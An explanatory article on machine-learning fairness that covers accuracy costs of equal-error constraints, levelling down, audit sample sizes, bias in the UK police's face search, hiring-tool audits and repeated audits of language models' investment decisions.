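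Staying close to t is an advantage only if the goal is to flag the same share of people everywhere. If a smaller share of people have high incomes in another state than in California, an accurate model should flag a smaller share there. The racial gap is a better measure of fairness between groups, and adjusting the predictions after training left a slightly smaller gap than STABLE did (4.0 points against 5.2).

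STABLE's guarantee also assumes a pure subpopulation shift. Such a shift doesn't change the gap between the groups, so the guarantee adds only control over the overall share flagged. The assumption doesn't hold for these states. If it did, a model's overall share flagged would change with the white share of the population at a rate equal to its racial gap. For ordinary training, the share flagged would have differed by 12.2 points between a population with no white residents and one with only white residents, but the trend across the 11 states implied a difference of just 4.1 points. The states must therefore differ in other ways, such as their mix of jobs.

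STABLE requires the race of everyone in the training data, but not the race of the people it makes predictions about or the racial mix of the target population. However, Taturyan and colleagues chose some of its settings using data from three more states. A developer with records from only one state would have to choose those settings without seeing how the model performed elsewhere.

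## What closing a group gap costs in overall accuracy

A developer who requires equal error rates across groups has fewer models to choose from. If the most accurate model has unequal rates, the developer must accept more errors overall. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, how large the loss is, and whether the worse-served group gains anything from equal rates.

### The case for putting accuracy first

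Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 90% of them from a majority group. Ordinary training gives a model that misclassifies 10% of majority patients and 30% of minority patients. The best model with equal error rates misclassifies 22% of each group. The ordinary model makes 900 + 300 = 1,200 mistakes, and the equal-error model makes 2,200. Equalizing the error rates prevents 80 mistakes about minority patients and adds 1,080 about majority patients. Someone who gives every patient the same weight has a strong reason to keep the ordinary model.

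On the data where a developer imposes it, a constraint can never improve on the lowest possible average error. A search through all the available models already includes those that meet the constraint, so

cost of the constraint = lowest average error among models that meet it − lowest average error among all models ≥ 0

The cost is zero only if one of the most accurate models already meets the constraint. The same reasoning applies to any average. If a hospital considers a missed illness five times as bad as a false alarm, it can weight its mistakes accordingly, and a constraint still can't improve the best weighted average. The fact that accuracy treats all mistakes alike is therefore a weak objection to this view.

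A better objection is that the proof covers only the patients in the hospital's data, while the hospital wants few mistakes among its future patients. The model with the lowest average error on the source data may not have the lowest on those future patients, the target population. If so, a constraint that rules out that model can help.

### How a different mix of patients changes the answer

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) work out when this happens for two groups. They assume that each model's average error within a group is the same in the source and the target, so only the groups' shares change. Ordinary training then does at least as well as the equal-error model in the target if

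majority's share of the target ≥ (minority's ordinary error − equal error) / (minority's ordinary error − majority's ordinary error)

For the hospital, the right side is (30 − 22) / (30 − 10), or 40%. Equality improves overall accuracy only if the "majority" makes up less than 40% of the people the model serves:

| Majority's share of the target | Ordinary model's error | Equal-error model's error |
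|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 22% |
| 60% | 18% | 22% |
| 40% | 22% | 22% |
| 20% | 26% | 22% |

The threshold depends on how much the minority gains. If the equal-error model had a 14% error rate in each group, it would improve overall accuracy whenever the majority's share was below 80%. If its error rate were 30% or more, it would not improve overall accuracy for any majority share, because the minority would gain nothing.

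The source is never below the threshold, because ordinary training has already found the lowest average error there. The equality constraint can therefore raise overall accuracy only if the minority's share is larger in the target than in the source by enough to cross the threshold. If the increase is small, the constraint may still lower overall accuracy. The formula no longer applies if a new scanner or a change in the disease alters the error rates within groups.

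### When the best model is fair but the constraint selects another

Under this kind of shift, requiring equal error rates is safe if the best model for the target happens to have them. A model that misclassifies 22% of each group misclassifies 22% of any mixture of them, so the best equal-error model is the same in the source and the target. If that model is also the best of all models for the target, a developer who requires equal error rates on the source data will find it.

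Equalized odds is less safe, because a model can meet it with many missed illnesses and few false alarms, or the reverse. Suppose the target has 250 ill and 250 healthy people in each of two groups, A and B. The source data are the same except that 200 of the ill people in group B are missing, because they never reached a doctor. The developer has three models to choose from:

| | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | Error in source | Error in target |
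|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rates | A 10%, B 40% | A 30%, B 10% | 18.1% | 22.5% |
| Equalized odds, few flags | 55% in both | 1% in both | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Equalized odds, many flags | 10% in both | 30% in both | 22.5% | 20.0% |

The last model, which satisfies equalized odds, is the best one for the target. But ill people make up half of the target and only 37.5% of the source, so a developer who imposes equalized odds on the source data picks the model with few flags instead. That model does worse in the target than the model with unequal rates, which ordinary training would have chosen.

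Maity and colleagues prove that training on the source with equalized odds imposed recovers the best target model, however badly the source represents the groups, if that model satisfies equalized odds and the outcome is equally common overall in the source and the target. They also give a more general condition that allows some change in how common the outcome is.

They tested this by predicting who would reoffend among defendants scored with COMPAS. The source kept the original mix of four groups, defined by sex and race. The target had equal numbers from each group and the same overall rate of reoffending. Over 100 random splits, imposing equalized odds raised accuracy in the target from 63.4% to 65.2% and lowered it in the source from 66.8% to 66.0%. On census income data, it raised accuracy in the target from 84.8% to 85.2% and lowered it in the source from 84.7% to 84.3%.

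These experiments confirm that a constraint can help on real records. But the researchers built the targets to suit the theorem, with equal numbers of men and women, which no court sees. They advise developers to check whether a constraint improves performance in the target before relying on it.

### A fairer comparison with ordinary training

A developer who knows the target's mix of groups can train for that mix. In the hospital example, when the minority is 80% of the target, the equal-error model has an error rate of 22%, compared with 26% for the ordinary model. But a developer who gives the minority 80% of the weight in training can still choose the equal-error model, and may find another model with a lower average error.

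Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that many studies of fairness methods compare a fairness-constrained model with an ordinary one trained on the wrong mix of groups. If the constraint happens to give more weight to an under-represented group, fairness appears to improve accuracy, although correcting the mix would have done so more directly.

Full correction has a cost when the group is small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people in the training data belong to the minority, but the minority is half of the target. Each of the 50 then has to count 19 times as much as a majority member, and the model learns their individual quirks. Asiaee and Aryan bound the resulting extra loss in the target, for smooth, bowl-shaped losses with a penalty on large parameters:

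extra loss ≤ a × (λ − target share)² + c × (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

Here λ is the total weight on the minority, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of minority and majority examples, and a and c are constants. The first term is the penalty for training on the wrong mix, and a is larger when the groups need more different models. The second is the penalty for relying on few examples. The bound is lowest at a compromise between the two mixes, which statisticians call shrinkage:

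λ = (1 − γ) × minority's share of the target + γ × minority's share of the training data

γ = b / (a + b), where b = c × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

With plenty of data, γ is close to 0, so the developer should correct almost fully. If the minority sample is tiny or the groups need similar models, γ is close to 1 and ordinary training is almost as good. The constants are usually unknown, so in practice developers try several values of γ and keep the one that performs best on held-out training data.

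In a simulation with 2,000 people, the minority was 10% of the training data and 50% of the target. The loss was lowest, at 0.542, when the minority received about 30% of the training weight, halfway between the two. It was 0.551 with ordinary training and 0.556 with full correction. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.04, so the simulation is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any practical advantage.

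The most striking result comes from census income data. With 1,000 training records, women were 5% of the source and half of the target:

| Method | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% |
| Ordinary training with demographic parity | 76.2% |
| Corrected mix, with shrinkage | 77.5% |

The fairness constraint seems to raise accuracy by 1.4 points compared with ordinary training, but it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points compared with the corrected model. This illustrates the argument well, but the figures are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, where ordinary training on 1,000 records reached 82.3% accuracy even though only 1% of the records were from women.

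Elsewhere in the paper, correcting the mix changed the estimated accuracy loss much less. When women were 30% of the income training data, demographic parity lowered accuracy by 4.1 points compared with ordinary training and 4.5 points compared with the corrected model. For COMPAS, with Black defendants as 30% of the training data, the losses were 3.8 and 4.5 points. Using ordinary training as the baseline slightly understated the loss, but it was substantial either way.

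That loss of accuracy comes from enforcing demographic parity, which even a perfect model can fail, so requiring equal error rates might reduce accuracy less. Correcting the mix of men and women in the training data also narrowed the gap without the constraint. When women were 10% of the training data, the correction reduced the difference between the shares of men and women flagged from 9.8 points to 8.2 and raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1%.

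Asiaee and Aryan's method requires the mix of groups in the target population, which a developer may be able to get from a census. A developer who doesn't know the mix can't correct for it, so has more reason to look at the worst-served group's error rate.

### Levelling down

In the examples so far, the minority gained something from equality, even where the total number of mistakes rose. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) discuss losses that help nobody. They imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than white patients. The hospital can flag more of the Black patients about whom the system is least certain, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually there are too many false alarms to continue. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by flagging fewer white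 patients and missing some of their cancers.

Software for fair machine learning often does this automatically, because it looks for the most accurate model with equal rates. Here are some invented figures for two groups with 100 cancers each:

| | Found in group A | Found in group B | Mistakes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Lower A and raise B | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| Raise B part of the way | 90 | 80 | 2 |
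| Raise B all the way | 90 | 90 | 22 |

To find ten more cancers in group B, the hospital flags 22 more people, 12 of them healthy, for a net increase of two mistakes. Finding the next ten requires flagging 40 more people, 30 of them healthy, which adds a net 20 mistakes. The hospital could instead stop flagging 18 people in group A, 10 ill and 8 healthy, which adds a net two mistakes. Software that maximises accuracy under an equality constraint will therefore select 80 in each group over 90 in each.

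Raising group B's accuracy part of the way is better for group A than holding both groups at 80%, no worse for group B, and produces fewer errors in total. An equality constraint rules out this option because it leaves a 10-point gap between the groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both reached equality partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. They propose setting a minimum for every group instead, such as finding at least 80% of cancers, so that lowering one group's rate never counts as progress. On census income data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering the men's rate. This lowered overall accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, as raising B all the way does in the table. They demonstrated the minimum on training data, so their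 results don't show how well it holds for new people.

Some philosophers defend levelling down because they think equality has value in itself, even when nobody is better off. A more practical argument is that a company has more reason to improve its model for a neglected group if it can't sell a model that works better for everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such goals could justify levelling down in particular cases. They object that developers seldom offer any justification and often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell which groups the model now performs worse for.

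With image models, the loss can extend to the group that fairness was supposed to help. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested fairness methods on the CelebA photographs. The models had to recognise 13 attributes such as glasses or a smile, and the groups were people labelled male and everyone else. The table shows the average share of people with an attribute whom the models recognised, before and after each method:

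| Method | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 73.9% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 12.5 → 3.8 points |
| FairMixup | 80.9% → 47.9% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 8.0 → 3.6 points |
| Reweighting | 72.3% → 67.4% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 15.2 → 7.7 points |
| Domain-independent training | 72.3% → 75.6% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 15.2 → 9.6 points |

The penalty and FairMixup made the models much worse for both groups, but they would look successful if only the gap were reported. Reweighting improved performance for one group and worsened it for the other. Domain-independent training improved recognition for both, but it also produced more false alarms, and accuracy in the worse-served group fell from 89.5% to 88.9%.

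Zietlow and colleagues blame memorisation, which also held back group DRO at first. Once a large network has memorised its training images, a penalty on the gap between the groups' training errors has little to correct. The gap on new images comes from the network's failure to generalise. A method can still narrow that gap by making the network less accurate for every group, since random guessing satisfies equalized odds.

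The same trade-off appeared in medicine. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained models on X-rays from Boston and Stanford and compared groups by race, sex and age. For three of the methods they tested, they gradually increased the weight on equalized odds. The gaps eventually closed, but the AUC fell and the predicted risks became less reliable in every group. Whenever a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too.

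Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that try to help the worst-served group, including group DRO. None did better than balancing the groups in the training data. They conclude that the most accurate risk estimates, with one cut-off for everyone, are probably the best choice, as Corbett-Davies and Goel had recommended. That conclusion is reasonable for the methods they tried, but their results are weaker evidence about methods that adjust a model after training, which they did not test.

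### Where equality cost almost nothing

Other researchers have found the cost too small to matter. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
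- San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the rental properties most likely to have serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to leave school.
- The last case used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools, to pick 1,000 projects unlikely to reach their funding goal.

In each case the researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who had the predicted problem. They measured fairness by the true positive rate, the share of those with the problem whom the programme would reach. They set a separate cut-off for each group so that this rate was equal across groups and the total number selected stayed the same, then applied the cut-offs to people from a later period.

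Without the adjustment, the Kansas programme would have reached at-risk white people at 1.4 to 2 times the rate of at-risk Black people. The adjustment made the rates nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the population studied, varied more. In all four settings, equalizing the rates changed precision by at most one percentage point. The tests were not large enough to rule out some loss of precision, but a one-point loss would be small compared with the gaps that were closed.

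Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that short lists are part of the reason. People just above and just below a high cut-off have similar risks, so exchanging them hardly changes the number of correct choices. Suppose a programme with 500 places moves 50 of them from one group to another. If 24 of the people who lose a place are at risk, and 23 of those who gain one are, the list has one fewer correct choice and precision falls by 0.2 percentage points. With a longer list, the programme might have to go much further down one group's ranking to equalize the rates, and precision could fall more.

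A negligible drop in overall accuracy can still be a serious loss for the 24 people at risk who lose their place. Because the number of places is fixed, giving more to one group leaves fewer for another. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compares eight methods for reducing bias on tabular data (records in rows and columns) and also finds that gains for one group come with corresponding losses for another. In the earlier results with images, by contrast, some methods harmed both groups.

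In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat specialised fairness methods across seven datasets. This suggests that it is worth tuning ordinary training carefully before giving up accuracy for fairness. Methods that penalised group gaps directly did well on fairness measures but clearly reduced performance. RandAugment, which randomly alters training images and was not designed for fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets.

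These results are compatible with the accuracy-first argument. If a method raises average accuracy and narrows a gap, the original model wasn't the most accurate one available. Developers rarely find the best possible model, so they can often raise average accuracy and narrow the gap at the same time.

### Remedies that needn't harm another group

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that a trade-off is unavoidable when nothing can make the model more accurate for the worse-served group, because the only way to equalize accuracy is then to reduce it for everyone else.

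Changing cut-offs, imposing constraints and reweighting groups mostly change the balance of mistakes without adding information. More data, more informative inputs and better labels can reduce the total number of mistakes. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites earlier work in which researchers made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

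Zietlow and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit by generating new faces that combine features of similar real ones. With 10,000 real training images, this raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and accuracy in the worse-served group from 85.7% to 85.9%. These gains are tiny, but neither group lost accuracy. The gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points, however, so the less accurate model was fairer by the equal opportunity criterion.

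The trade-off came back when they divided people into four groups by sex and the attribute to be recognised. With 160,000 real images, adding more generated images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. When they generated images without favouring any group, the average barely changed and the lowest group gained only 0.1 points.

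Better labels may be the most neglected way to close group gaps in medical models. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 Boston reports that software had labelled "no finding", and the label was right only 64.1% of the time. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst, and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. Correcting them could improve predictions for older patients without worsening them for younger ones, whereas a fairness constraint would equalize errors measured against faulty labels. But the radiologist read only the reports, so the check couldn't detect illnesses that the original radiologists had missed.

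All of these remedies have drawbacks. New tests and expert labels cost money, and adding data from another hospital can make predictions worse for some groups. A hospital may also have to decide what to do with its current model while it collects better data.

### The costs each view accepts

The three views differ on the invented cancer figures. People who want equal error rates would choose 80 and 80 or 90 and 90. Most of them would presumably rather accept the 22 extra mistakes at 90 and 90 than have the hospital miss cancers it can already find. Only someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to prefer 80 and 80 to 90 and 80.

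Those who put the worst-served group first would also choose 90 and 90 if they looked only at missed cancers. But they have to limit false alarms, because a model that flags everyone misses no cancers. They don't object to the gap itself. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds the requirement that no group could do better without another doing worse. This rules out 80 and 80, which harms group A without helping group B.

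People who want the best prediction for every group would keep the accurate risk estimates and use the same cut-off for both groups. If missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, they would lower that cut-off for everyone. They accept that the model may still find fewer of group B's cancers, but they would pay for a better scan or more reliable diagnoses if that could help the model find more of them.

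## What an audit can show about a system in use

An audit can measure how often a system made mistakes about the people it covered. People who rely on the audit usually also want to know whether a gap it found between groups exists among everyone else the system serves, and whether that gap will still be there next year. Gender Shades shows that audits can be useful, since all three companies it audited later lowered their error rates for darker-skinned women. But Buolamwini and Gebru had a correct label for every face, which auditors of a system in use often lack.

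To compare error rates, an auditor needs each person's group, the system's prediction and the true outcome, for enough people in every group. The auditor also has to know which cut-off the system uses and which version of the model made the predictions.

### How many people an audit needs

For an error rate measured on a random sample, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / number of people)

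If an audit finds a 10% error rate among 200 people, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 6% or as high as 14%. A gap between two groups is less certain because both rates are uncertain. With 200 people in each group and error rates of about 10%, the margin on the gap is about 6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,730 people in each group.

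Even with records from 10,000 patients, an audit could barely distinguish the hypothetical clinic's 2-point gap between older and younger patients from no gap, because the margin of error is 1.9 points.

Rates of missed illness are harder to measure because they are based only on patients who are ill. If 20 of the 200 patients are ill and the model misses two of them, the 10% miss rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Finding no significant gap in a group this small is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists.

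Auditors who test many groups can mistake chance differences for real gaps. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no gap exists in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings that chance back to about 5% but makes real gaps easier to miss. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few groups in advance and treat gaps in any others as leads to check on new data.

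### Missing outcomes and estimated groups

The clinic gives only flagged patients a further test, so it soon learns which of them are ill but may never learn which of the others are. Similarly, a bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

Suppose an auditor has 200 patients but knows the outcomes of only 160, and the model was wrong about 16 of those. The measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 8%, if the model was right about the other 40, to 28%, if it was wrong about all of them. That range is much wider than the sampling margin, and auditing more patients won't narrow it if a fifth of the outcomes are still missing.

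The clinic could instead test a random sample of the patients it didn't flag. Among them were 500 older patients, 25 of whom were ill. A sample of 100 of these older patients would contain about five who were ill, and the clinic could then estimate that the model misses between 1% and 10% of illness in the older group. That range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 5.6%, and a larger sample would narrow it.

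Outcomes can also be recorded later for some groups than for others. If people in poor areas wait a year for a diagnosis and everyone else waits three months, an audit after six months will undercount the illness that the model missed in poor areas. A later audit would count those cases, but the clinic may have replaced the model by then.

Group membership is often missing too. An auditor may have to guess people's race from their names or addresses, and wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the guesses are unrelated to the model's errors,

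measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled as group A who really belong to it, and b is the same for group B. With error rates of 10% and 20% and labels that are right 80% of the time, the auditor would measure 12% and 18%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. If the guesses and the model tend to fail on the same people, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

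### Testing the British police's face search

An auditor can avoid these problems by recruiting volunteers, since their identities and groups are known. The most detailed recent example concerns the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police search it for matches to an unknown person, such as someone in a CCTV image. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Cognitec's software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check them.

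The Home Office commissioned a test of facial recognition from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. For the test, described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets reported their own ethnicity and gender and posed for several kinds of photograph. The laboratory added their pictures to about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

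It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in this database and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had left out. The first set measures how often the software finds the right person. In the second set, the person isn't in the database, so any match above the threshold is a false positive.

With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But software with no threshold always returns somebody, whether or not the person is in the database. These are the results at five thresholds:

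| | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| False positives, White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| False positives, Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| False positives, Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| False positives, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

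An auditor testing the same software would have correctly found no gap in false positives at a threshold of 0.9 and very large gaps at 0.7. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a comparison by ethnicity alone would have missed most of the pattern.

There is also a gap at the highest threshold, 0.9, where the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the White ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. Missed matches and false positives harm different people. When the software fails to find someone, a crime may go unsolved. A false positive can bring the police to an innocent person whose photograph is in the database and who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person they are looking for.

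### How certain the results are

The test ran thousands of searches but included only 60 Black women, and several photographs of one person are likely to succeed or fail together. The laboratory's standard error for the women's false positive rate at 0.8 is 2.6 points, which gives a margin of about 5 points either way, roughly twice what the same number of unrelated searches would have given.

The false positive rate of 0.04% for White volunteers has a standard error of 0.04 points. The two figures would be equal if only one White volunteer had produced any false positives, which may well be what happened. Journalists reported that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as White women, but that ratio is 9.9% divided by 0.1%, and the 0.1% is little more than a guess. The difference of nearly 10 points is well established, but the ratio could easily be 30 or 300.

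The laboratory made a dozen main comparisons and chose not to adjust for their number. The largest differences, by ethnicity and between Black women and Black men, would still be significant after an adjustment because both p-values are below 0.001. The difference in false positives between all women and all men (3.8% against 1.5%) has a p-value of 0.025 and would no longer be significant.

A more serious problem is that the laboratory can count a system as equitable if its differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a setting of 0.9, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. This 7-point gap had a p-value of 0.051, so the software passed. A smaller test would have let larger gaps pass, which gives suppliers a reason to prefer small tests.

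The rates also don't carry over directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while CCTV images often aren't, and the real database is about a hundred times larger. Its mix of people is different as well. The laboratory calculated who would be the top false match at a threshold of 0.7 if the people in the search photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales:

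| | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The share of searches with a false match would fall from 34% with an even mix of groups to 13%, entirely because of a subpopulation shift. Black women's share of the false matches would still be about nine times their share of the people arrested.

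### The argument over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

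In its documents, the council accepts that the higher threshold reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". In a statement quoted by the news site DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said the decision was meant to protect the public from dangerous people. The council also reissued training on the checks officers have to make, and argued that those checks protect people from the bias.

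Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, said that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

The drop from 56% to 14% can't settle the argument, because it counts leads and not correct identifications. Here are two invented accounts of 100 searches that both fit it:

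| | Few suspects in the database | Many suspects in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects in the database | 15 | 60 |
| Old threshold, correct leads | 15 | 56 |
| Old threshold, false leads | 41 | 0 |
| Higher threshold, correct leads | 14 | 14 |
| Higher threshold, false leads | 0 | 0 |

In the first account, the higher threshold removed one correct lead and 41 that pointed to innocent people. In the second, all 42 leads it removed were correct. The laboratory's results are closer to the first, since raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of correct matches. But blurred CCTV images score lower than clear photographs, so the police may have lost a much larger share. They could find out by following up a random sample of the removed leads and counting how many were correct.

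The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office said that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are substantial.

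### What happened after the test

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. If only the operator of a system sees an audit, it is free to decide whether to act on the findings.

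The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, made by IDEMIA, and plans to use it in a new national face-matching service. It chose the algorithm partly on bidders' results in the Home Office's own test environment. It says independent tests found settings at which the algorithm has no significant variation between groups. This is good news, but whether variation counts as significant depends on how many people took part in the test, and police forces may want different settings from those that pass.

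The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, reported on these searches of stored images, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR), in November 2026. It found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces.

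These findings matter because the laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the officers who check its matches, and the Home Office's defence of the system relies on those officers. If some of them treat a match as proof, a false positive is more dangerous than the official description implies. However, the inspectorate's findings don't include an error rate for these checks, so the number of false matches that get through is still unknown.

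The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the software vendor CaraComp. Police don't always log their searches, according to the same article, and without a log auditors can't reconstruct why someone became a suspect.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO found weaker compliance in searches of stored images than in live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. The ICO wants police forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for new laws and an independent watchdog.

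A police force can also act on an audit before anyone compels it to. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that Essex Police stopped using its live facial recognition cameras after a study found possible racial bias. The force worked with the supplier on the software, commissioned a further academic assessment and changed its procedures before deciding it could use the cameras again.

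### Hiring tools that look fair on average

Employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job, so audits of hiring tools usually compare how often the tool recommends applicants from each group. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, which flags a position if the tool recommends applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most recommended group.

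Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, describes a study of one vendor's tool that covered 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. The researchers found no adverse impact on any racial group when they pooled all the recommendations, but they found it in many positions when they looked at each one separately. Of the Black applicants, 26% had applied for a position where the tool failed the four-fifths rule for their group, as had 15% of the Asian applicants.

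Equal recommendation rates overall can hide unequal rates for particular jobs. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones. Another 100 from each group apply for finance jobs, and it recommends 20 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones. Overall, the tool recommends 80 of 200 people from each group, but a Black applicant for a finance job is half as likely to be recommended as a white one.

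An employer who reads only the vendor's pooled result could therefore believe the tool is fair and use it for a position where it isn't. The researchers estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have gone forward if the tool had recommended them at the same rate as those from the most favoured group. That is 1% of all applications in the study, but a much larger share of those from these two groups.

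Testing each position separately can leave too few applicants for a reliable result. Suppose the tool recommends 30% of a large group and would also recommend 30% of a smaller group in the long run. If only 50 people from the smaller group apply, the position will fail the four-fifths rule by chance about one time in seven. An auditor should report how many applicants each result is based on and whether the same kind of job keeps failing.

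The comparison also can't show whether the recommendations were right, because it measures a kind of demographic parity. A controlled evaluation could compare applicants with similar qualifications, but only data on job performance would show the tool's errors.

The study also found that the tool can reject the same people at every employer that uses it. No single employer's audit could detect this, because each employer sees only its own applicants. At most 600,000 people in the study could have applied more than once, so the evidence on repeated rejection comes from a minority of them.

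### When an audited model changes

Unlike a clinic that runs its own model, an organisation that uses a language model over the internet usually doesn't decide when the model is replaced, because the provider can alter or withdraw it at any time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit of such models over 13 months to test how long it stayed accurate.

In the audit, a model reads a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university change. The 36 names signal the founder's sex and one of six origins. Combined with six universities, three of them elite, they make 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini ran the audit on models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with six different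 pitches in the last round, and made 248,400 calls in total.

Of the four models from the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. These are some of its preferences, in standard deviations of the amount invested. A positive number means the first group got more money.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite or other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
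| Women or men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma or white American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese or American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British or American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university shrank from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. The model's name and the wording of the prompts had not changed. In a joint test of nine such effects, the pattern differed between the first two rounds (p = 0.005).

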